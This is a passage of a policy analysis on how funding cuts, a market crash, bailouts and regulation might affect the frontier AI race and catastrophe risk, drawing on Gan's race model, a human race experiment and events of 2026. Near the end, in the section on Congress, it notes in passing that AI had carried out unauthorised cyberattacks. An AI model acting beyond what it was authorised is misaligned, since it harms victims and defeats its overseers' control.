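2. A one-month head start raises its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%. With a prize of 3*B*, that adds 0.05*B* to an expected value of 2*B*, or 2.5%.
3. If all three developers arrived a month earlier, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would fall by some percentage, *V*. If only one does, it falls by about a third of *V*, because each company's models cause a third of the danger.
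4. The developer therefore speeds up until *V*/3 equals its total gain of 2.75%, which makes *V* about 8.3%.

A common rule shifts all three developers' timelines together, so nobody's chance of winning changes. Each developer then gains only 0.25% by arriving a month earlier and loses all of *V*. The best rule for the three companies therefore slows development until *V* is only 0.25%.

In Gan's main example, racing developers use 50% of their computing for capability research and get through the critical period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. If only one developer adopts that low share, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls by 18 percentage points to 57%, about a quarter of the drop under the common rule.

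Gan assumed these numbers rather than estimating them from data, so the model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project. Gan also chose how strongly a head start affects the prize so that racing developers would spend exactly 50% on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the best common rule still lowers it to about 4%. If the chance at full speed is below roughly 12%, the model can no longer reproduce the assumed race.

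### A smaller budget or a smaller prize

If all three developers cut the share of their computing used for research from 50% to 25%, the critical period would lengthen from 18 months to only 22.1 months. Gan assumes that research with half the computing still runs at about 71% of its original speed. Computing also doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so a slower developer has more computing when it reaches the later stages.

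Gan doesn't model funding cuts, but the same equations show roughly what they would do if developers kept spending half of their computing on research:

| Each developer's computing | Length of the critical period |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months, as in Gan's example | 18 months |
| Half as much throughout, but still doubling every 6 months | 22 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22 months |
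| Stops growing when the period begins | 32 months |
| A tenth as much throughout, but still doubling every 6 months | 33 months |

Developers in the model wouldn't keep research at 50%, however, because their reward for speed would be as large as before. If each lost a quarter of its computing, it would raise research's share to 67% by taking computing from customers, and still finish in 18 months. If each lost half, it would raise research's share to the maximum of 95% and finish only about nine days late.

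Real developers could hardly treat their customers like this. Gan leaves out the revenue from customers, which a company short of cash needs to pay for its chips. Such a company might well protect customers and cut research. But the example shows why a smaller budget may do less than expected. The company still wants to win, so it has a reason to protect whatever makes it faster.

A smaller prize changes that reason. Gan varies how much of the industry's final value goes to the winner and leaves everything else the same:

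| Prize as a share of the industry's value | Winner's value compared with a loser's | Computing spent on research | Length of the critical period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 50% | 4 times | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 75% | 10 times | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Halving the prize's share lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%, while halving everyone's computing would lower it to 66% if developers kept research at 50%. The 66% figure is probably too low, because safety research in the model makes the same progress with half the chips.

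In the model, the prize is the gap between winning and losing, so a fall in share prices doesn't necessarily shrink it. Developers would race exactly as before if a crash halved the value of winners and losers alike, and harder if it bankrupted the losers but spared the winner. The autumn of 2026 slightly resembled the second case, since investors were much keener on Anthropic than on OpenAI. Taxing the biggest AI profits at a higher rate would narrow the gap, as would requiring the winner to share its technology. Gan finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their research findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. But foreign rivals could read the findings too.

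If a higher cost of capital led developers to discount the future at 4% a year instead of 3%, they would lose more by arriving late and would accept slightly more danger to avoid that (*V* would rise from 8.3% to 8.5%).

One of the model's results is encouraging for supporters of cuts. If a shortage of money drove out one of the three developers, the remaining two would spend 11% of their computing on research and take about 28 months. This assumes they don't take over the failed company's chips and researchers, which they probably would in a real bankruptcy.

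### Falling behind

Gan treats developers as equally matched. In practice, a shortage of money would leave some behind, and they might take more risks to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people behave this way.

In one experiment, online volunteers played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was highest for a winner who had chosen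 Unsafe every time, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The results did not support either of the preregistered hypotheses. People played Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and those who liked risk in a separate test were no more likely than others to play Unsafe.

The researchers then explored other possible predictors of people's choices, and the best was the rival's previous move. Among people who had played Safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe.

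The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of playing Unsafe by about 26%, so people who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when people's first-round choices were excluded. It also did not appear among people who had just played Unsafe. In a simpler analysis that did not account for the previous round's combination of moves, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

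A developer short of money resembles a trailing player only if its rivals still have money. If every developer loses the same proportion of its funding, no developer falls behind. A company can also be behind without being short of money, as Meta might be. Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary how much money players had, and no player could go bankrupt. Players also risked only their own earnings, whereas a careless AI developer endangers other people.

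Developers' tendency to copy a rival's last move may matter more here. If one developer cut its safety testing to save money, better-funded rivals might cut theirs too to avoid losing ground, even though they could afford to keep it.

### What two listings suggest about investors

*OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman ruled out listing OpenAI's shares that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of safety concerns. Later that month he said he didn't want to add pressure while OpenAI worked out how to show that its models were safe. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (Raj, 2026) reports that he feared the company might put investors' expectations ahead of safety, but also thought it would be bad for the world if OpenAI waited too long.

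Safety may have been only part of the reason. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027, although she left open an earlier date. She added that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March "gives us flexibility", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). OpenAI was also seeking more money at the time from private investors, who have expectations too.

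If Altman is right about the pressure, Friar's remark is a problem for supporters of cuts. OpenAI could wait to list because it had plenty of private money. With less, it might have had to list sooner and face the pressure Altman wanted to avoid.

Anthropic went ahead with its listing on 19 November. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive argued that the industry had to slow down enough to develop AI safely. Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as people intend). Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

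So investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay, but there are several reasons not to conclude much from the rise:

- Index funds had to buy the shares that same day.
- The delay was probably old news. Tech Trenches argues that it is the same one Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus in October, so investors could have known about it before they bought.
- Anthropic had plenty of cash and could easily afford six weeks.
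- Investors couldn't have stopped the delay by voting. Mowshowitz expects the founders to control the company indefinitely through a special share.

Delaying a product would be a harder test. Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. It released two new models ten days before it listed. But it is also holding back the general release of some newer models until it has better filters against misuse, which could reduce its sales sooner than a late training run would.

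Amodei doesn't trust the market to keep developers careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he proposed embedded evaluators, he warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom".

### Safety research when money is short

No leading developer seems to have published its safety spending through a period of financial strain, so there is no direct evidence on whether a shortage of money would reduce it. Anthropic didn't disclose its safety budget in its prospectus, but it said that safety work is "resource-intensive" and competes with computing and salaries for limited funds. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to Wang and Soni.

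Anthropic would gain little speed by cutting that 6%. With the values used earlier, the AI Futures Project's model implies that moving all of it to capability research would shorten the time needed for a year's progress by about two and a half weeks. The loss to safety could be much larger. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing, so a developer that cut its safety computing to zero would learn half as fast. One that halved it would learn about 15% more slowly. Nobody has measured these effects, but if the estimates are roughly right, a developer that cared about its own survival would protect safety research in a shortage.

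A developer's contracts also affect what it can cut. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed. If growth slowed, the company would have to cut spending it could reduce quickly, such as hiring. Safety teams could suffer even if nobody thought their work unimportant.

For now, Anthropic is moving staff into safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow, including some who lead capability research. Anthropic calls its recent safety measures experiments and hasn't made them permanent. It also took them after raising over $100 billion, so we can't tell from them what it would do with less money.

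The closest evidence comes from other industries, and it is discouraging. The heavy polluters that Hartzmark and Shue studied polluted more when capital became more expensive.

Investors and governments could protect safety research by setting a minimum for it. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Developers respond by racing harder, shifting computing from customers to other research until it uses the remaining 75%, but the extra safety research more than offsets the added risk. The requirement lowers the risk more than halving every developer's computing would, and it doesn't shrink anyone's budget. It works only if someone can check that developers don't relabel ordinary research as safety work.

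### Who fills the gap

**Hyperscalers** would gain the most from a general shortage of private capital, since they can pay for most of their data centres from their own profits. They also rent computing to developers that compete with them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers could favour their own AI models when they set prices or allocate computing. If a developer could no longer pay for the chips it rents, Google or Microsoft could use them for their own research. AI development as a whole might then slow only a little, and more of it might take place in companies that outside investors can barely influence.

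**Gulf and other state funds** have already replaced some private money, as the Emirati fund MGX did in OpenAI's autumn round. Such a fund could stay when other investors leave, but attach conditions unrelated to safety. If a state fund replaced safety-minded investors, the developer would have about as much money as before but fewer investors who asked about its safety tests.

**Chinese developers** don't need to attract the same investors as American ones. US rules already limit American investment in them, and government-backed funds in China kept investing through the trade war while private funds cut back. If state banks also lend to AI companies at low rates, those companies could keep growing while a shortage of private money slowed their American rivals. Nobody seems to have measured this lending.

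The American lead is short compared with the delays that a cut might cause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a single halving of research compute causes a lasting delay of about six months. A delay of that length would use up most or all of the lead if it affected every American developer and no Chinese one.

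A cut meant to slow AI could speed it up later if it allowed another serious competitor to catch up, which could intensify the race. If a fourth developer joins the three in Gan's main example, all of them raise research to the maximum of 95%, and the critical period shortens to less than 15 months.

Chinese developers also need advanced chips, and even with cheap credit they can't legally buy the ones the United States refuses to export. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks export controls give American companies room to slow down somewhat. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, especially if Chinese developers had to advance the frontier themselves instead of following others. If he is right, a moderate funding cut would be much less likely to give China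 the lead.

### Slowing the careful developers most

In *Slowing AI: Foundations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman warns against measures that slow the more careful developers most. Appeals to conscience are especially likely to have this effect, because they work best on companies whose investors, staff and customers already worry about safety. If those people withdrew from every AI company they could influence, the least careful developers might be barely affected.

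Gan's result on restraint by one developer probably overstates the benefit of such a campaign. If one company cuts research to 10% of its computing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so. But Gan treats all three as equally dangerous, and the improvement would be smaller if the safest one slowed down. Its rivals also may not slow down in response. If the prize were smaller than in Gan's main example, they would react to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

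People also disagree about which developers are careful. Anthropic says it puts safety first, but Mowshowitz disputes this. Amodei believes a careful company can do more to improve other companies' practices when it leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. Cutting investment in Anthropic would therefore reduce both its good influence and its contribution to the race, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

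Each form of financial pressure affects different companies. Market downturns and divestment have little effect on companies with large profits, whether or not they are careful about safety. The ChatGPT boycott sent many customers to Anthropic, which could improve the direction of AI if Anthropic really is safer than OpenAI. If several large countries taxed computing together, the tax would affect nearly every leading developer, but careful companies would pay as much as careless ones unless governments gave a discount for safety research.

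## Whether a crash makes AI easier to govern

A crash like the dot-com bust might delay AI by only a few months, but laws that followed it could last for decades. Some campaigners therefore care more about the chance a crash would create to pass such laws than about the money it would remove. Others expect a crash to make AI harder to govern, because voters would stop worrying about AI or because the government would step in to save the industry.

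### An opening for new rules

The AI safety campaigner Remmelt (2025), in *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, calls a crash the best bet for restricting AI. The argument has three steps:

1. Investors withdraw and journalists turn on AI companies. Executives are busy keeping their businesses alive and lose influence over politicians.
2. Groups with separate grievances join forces. They include environmentalists, artists, exploited workers and people who fight disinformation. None of them has to believe that AI could become superhuman.
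3. Together they press regulators to enforce existing laws and legislators to pass new ones, such as limits on computing power and data collection, protections for workers, and liability for harm that AI products cause.

Remmelt concedes that rules aimed specifically at superhuman AI would be harder to pass after a crash, because the public would doubt that such AI was possible. But the other rules could still make it difficult to develop general-purpose models commercially. Remmelt expects the opportunity to be brief, and thinks only a disaster or near-disaster caused by AI would offer a better one. On this view, campaigners should prepare even if they consider a crash unlikely.

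It is doubtful that a crash would reduce lobbying by the largest companies. Alphabet held $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026 (Horowitz, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*). A $100 million lobbying campaign would cost it 0.04% of that. A company in trouble may also lobby harder. When Nvidia's chief executive had to testify to Congress about his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, the company looked for Democratic lobbyists (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A crash would do more to reduce lobbying by start-ups and neoclouds, which have less money to spare.

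After the 2024 US election, Remmelt judged a crash less likely. The incoming Trump administration had close ties to technology investors, and Remmelt expected it to back the AI race even if demand for AI was too low. Remmelt's estimates of the chance of a crash have varied, and at one point exceeded 80%. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025) based its case partly on the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year. OpenAI still loses that much, but Anthropic now nearly covers its operating costs.

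### Less urgency and fewer donations

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2024 that a crash would hurt the people who warn about AI. Share prices could collapse while AI kept improving, perhaps just because revenue failed to double in a year. Many people would conclude that the warnings had been part of the hype. The issue would seem less urgent, and new rules would be harder to pass for some years. Todd doesn't think this reaction would be rational. If AI shares halved, he might expect transformative AI a couple of years later than he does now, but he would hardly change his view of how much support safety work deserves.

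That work would also have less money, because many of its donors own AI shares. As far as Todd knew, the foundation Good Ventures still had investments in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. The donors' other investments would probably fall too. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, 70% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year. If the AI shares lose half their value and everything else loses a fifth, the fortune shrinks to $590 million and the yearly donation falls from $50 million to about $30 million. Safety organisations might then be laying off staff just when Remmelt wants them to campaign.

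Owning AI shares also gives these donors more money to donate when AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most urgent, and less when it slows down. Investors call this mission hedging. Critics object that it creates a conflict of interest, because a donor with AI shares loses money if a strict law passes. Todd shares the concern, but calculates that a donor who sold all AI shares could give up more than nine-tenths of future returns if AI transformed the economy.

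Events in autumn 2026 have not yet tested the prediction about donations. Common Dreams' *Not One Dollar* reports that Anthropic's shares lost more than 20% within about a day of their first trades. But even a 25% fall would have left them above the listing price, and early investors had paid far less. Donors with stakes in Anthropic are probably much richer than when Todd wrote. Anthropic's $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations suggests that more charitable money now depends on one company, though much of it may go to causes other than AI safety. A later crash could therefore damage safety funding more than one in 2024 would have.

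### A burst that says little about the technology

Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, expects AI to keep advancing even if a bubble bursts. Investors can buy shares only in companies, which may not profit from AI progress. They have also made conflicting bets, for example that a few countries will run AI for the whole world and that every country will need its own data centres. When it becomes clear which bet was wrong, some shares will collapse even if AI is as important as everyone hoped. Leicht thinks leading developers would suffer less than many other companies, because investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years' computing.

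The political damage could still be serious. AI companies need governments to grant permits, buy their products and refrain from strict regulation. If falling share prices made politicians sceptical, they might withdraw some of this support, which would frighten investors further.

Like Remmelt, Leicht thinks environmentalists, copyright campaigners and unions would gain influence after a crash. But he fears that populists would use the crash to dismiss anyone who takes AI seriously, including people who propose careful rules. Policies against catastrophic risks would be especially vulnerable, because they depend on politicians believing that AI will progress quickly. Experts have spent years telling politicians that AI will be bigger than they expect, and politicians would remember those predictions after a crash.

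Leicht advises these experts to keep a low profile and return when interest revives. They could truthfully say that they had predicted better AI, not higher share prices, but this would only remind politicians of their boldest forecasts. A small crash might even help in the long run if politicians stopped judging AI by its latest products, since some of the greatest risks come from models that developers use internally.

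Remmelt wants campaigners to mobilise at once, while Leicht wants many of them to stay quiet. The better choice depends on whom a crash discredits. Campaigners against executives gain if voters blame those executives for reckless borrowing, but people who warned about AI's power lose credibility if voters conclude that AI doesn't work. Someone who had predicted both powerful AI and bad investments could most easily defend their record after a crash.

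### Bailouts and backstops

Governments might also protect AI companies because so many people depend on them. AI investment accounted for 20% to 40% of US economic growth in 2025, according to *we need a hardware moratorium now*, and pension savers own AI companies through index funds. In a recession, politicians who had planned to restrict data centres might hesitate to put more jobs at risk.

An early dispute about a rescue came in November 2025, when an OpenAI executive suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's infrastructure commitments, according to Semafor's *AI stocks fall on valuation concerns* (2025). A backstop is a promise to pay if the borrower can't. A White House adviser rejected the idea of AI bailouts, and Sam Altman then said OpenAI didn't want government guarantees for data centres.

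A federal loan guarantee is tempting because it costs the government nothing at first. Suppose a neocloud wants to borrow $10 billion and lenders demand 14% interest. With a guarantee they might accept 5%, saving the company $900 million a year. The government would pay only if the company defaulted, but could then owe up to $10 billion. Such guarantees could reverse most of the rise in borrowing costs caused by a loss of confidence.

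Chipmakers already provide similar guarantees, but investors dislike the risk. Nvidia's shares fell 5% the day after news that it might back an OpenAI data centre in Ohio with $250 billion, and the company halved its commitment, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*. In August, Nvidia limited its support to 25% of a project's cost, while Broadcom had guaranteed about 85% of a $35 billion deal for Anthropic. The head of the investment firm Apollo warns that many neoclouds would be unable to raise money without such guarantees. If chipmakers withdraw them, neoclouds will have more reason to ask the government for guarantees.

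Politicians have mostly ruled out an open rescue since the sell-off began. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). A resolution that progressive Democrats drafted for the House of Representatives (2026) opposes emergency loans, guarantees and capital injections for insolvent AI companies, and would leave them to ordinary bankruptcy. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026).

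Some conservatives agree. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, Bolt (2026) urges Republicans to embrace the House resolution, and Horowitz wants lenders and investors to bear any losses. But the resolution would not be binding. Its main sponsor, Greg Casar, wants a vote early in the new Congress to put every member on record, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*.

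Indirect help attracts less opposition. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call it a "covert bailout" when the government supports struggling companies through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They give three main examples:

- In the summer of 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important requirements, which makes the debt easier to sell.
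- On 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber security incidents.
- The Senate passed a bill that month to speed up permits for energy projects. It requires "reasonable financial assurances" that data centres will repay utilities for new infrastructure, but no payment upfront. If a data centre's owner went bankrupt, other customers might have to pay.

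"Bailout" is too strong a word for some of these measures. The first came before the sell-off, and the permit bill would help healthy companies too. But all three make AI projects cheaper or less risky for the companies involved. The second is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's promise in September that the government would not be a liability shield for AI developers (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

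The government also holds stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress authorised the government's 2008 bank stakes, but not these. The largest, in the chipmaker Intel, cost $8.9 billion, rose to as much as $61 billion and fell to about $41 billion in the sell-off, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The government therefore already has the kind of financial interest in AI that Sanders's proposed public fund would create.

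Trump has said it is "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia as well, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*. In July, Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI. Either stake would give Washington another reason to keep that company in business.

If the Federal Reserve responded to a crash by cutting interest rates, AI companies could borrow more cheaply, even if the Fed didn't intend to rescue them. Its staff have modelled a bust in which disappointing returns on AI lower share prices and raise unemployment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Pits AI Benefits Against Economic Disruption*. But the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, has long opposed market bailouts, and The Business Times' *Time for Warsh to be himself* urges him to keep raising rates to fight inflation.

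### Reform after 2001 and 2008

A crash can lead to both rescue and reform. In October 2008, less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Congress approved hundreds of billions of dollars to save other financial companies. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened supervision of large banks and created a consumer protection agency, did not pass until July 2010. According to the 2026 House resolution, the government propped up the financial industry without sweeping reforms. That understates Dodd-Frank, but the banks did get their money long before the new rules.

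The dot-com crash led to a law only after two accounting frauds. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, and Congress did little about corporate accounting for two years. Then the energy trader Enron collapsed, and in June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. Five weeks later President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made executives certify their companies' accounts and put auditors under a new regulator. Investors lost far more in the crash than in the two frauds, but the frauds gave Congress someone to blame and a specific problem to fix.

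Both laws dealt with what people thought had gone wrong. If an AI crash followed the same pattern, Congress would probably start with hidden debt and suppliers that finance their customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren already compares AI borrowing to the period before 2008. Rules on borrowing could make data centres more expensive to finance, but they would not require anyone to test a dangerous model.

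Reform can also come too late to matter. A law that took as long as Dodd-Frank, counting from the Nasdaq's peak in October 2026, would pass in August 2028. Bills already drafted could pass sooner.

The backlash may turn against the government too. Horowitz believes that the rescues of 2008 and 2009 helped create the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed government spending. The movement helped Republicans win the House in 2010, and major new financial rules had little chance after that. A rescue of the AI industry could similarly anger the public without building support for AI regulation.

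### Congress and the states since October

So far, the sell-off has not made AI seem less urgent. Leading proposals in Congress include safety standards, independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety group, and that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill to require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

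These proposals concern the most advanced AI, which Todd and Remmelt both expected to become harder to regulate after a crash. The sell-off is a poor test of that prediction because voters had little reason to think the technology had failed. AI was improving quickly and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, while investors doubted whether companies would earn enough from it.

The sell-off also did little to bring about the new proposals. In a September poll cited by AP, taken before the market peaked, 64% of Americans already thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats then won control of Congress in the midterm elections. Their victory also led banks to examine their data-centre loans more closely because they feared new rules, according to Omni's *Oro för AI-utbyggnaden*, although the banks had already been selling such loans for months.

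The Nvidia scandal may have had a more immediate effect than falling prices. After the company reinstated its chief executive, legislators from both parties pushed to include chip export limits in the annual defence bill, and House leaders of both parties supported the idea. As in 2002, a scandal gave legislators a specific problem to address.

Remmelt's alliance has its best chance in the states, where opposition to data centres has already united people with different grievances. In November, Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general can enforce existing consumer laws against AI companies without waiting for new ones.

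### What each view predicts for 2027

Trump can veto any federal bill, and he promotes self-policing by AI companies and sees the industry as driving the stock market. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. They need votes from four Republican senators to pass most bills, and from 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. A further fall in share prices could make Trump more protective of the industry, so a crash alone probably wouldn't bring a strict federal law in 2027. State rules and indirect federal help are more likely, and both could happen at once.

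| View | Prediction for 2027 if AI shares keep falling | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A crash opens the way to new rules (Remmelt) | States or Congress pass laws on data, liability or labour that AI companies oppose | Companies defeat or weaken these bills as easily as before |
| A crash discredits warnings (Todd) | Fewer voters worry about AI, bills on catastrophic risks stall and safety organisations lose funding | A frontier safety law passes while shares are falling |
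| A crash distorts AI policy while AI keeps advancing (Leicht) | Populist measures pass, careful safety rules stall and models continue to improve | Politicians who attack the companies also pass rules for frontier models |
| The government protects the industry | Washington offers guarantees, buys more stakes or loosens rules, and Trump vetoes bills that could lower share prices | A major AI company goes bankrupt without federal help |
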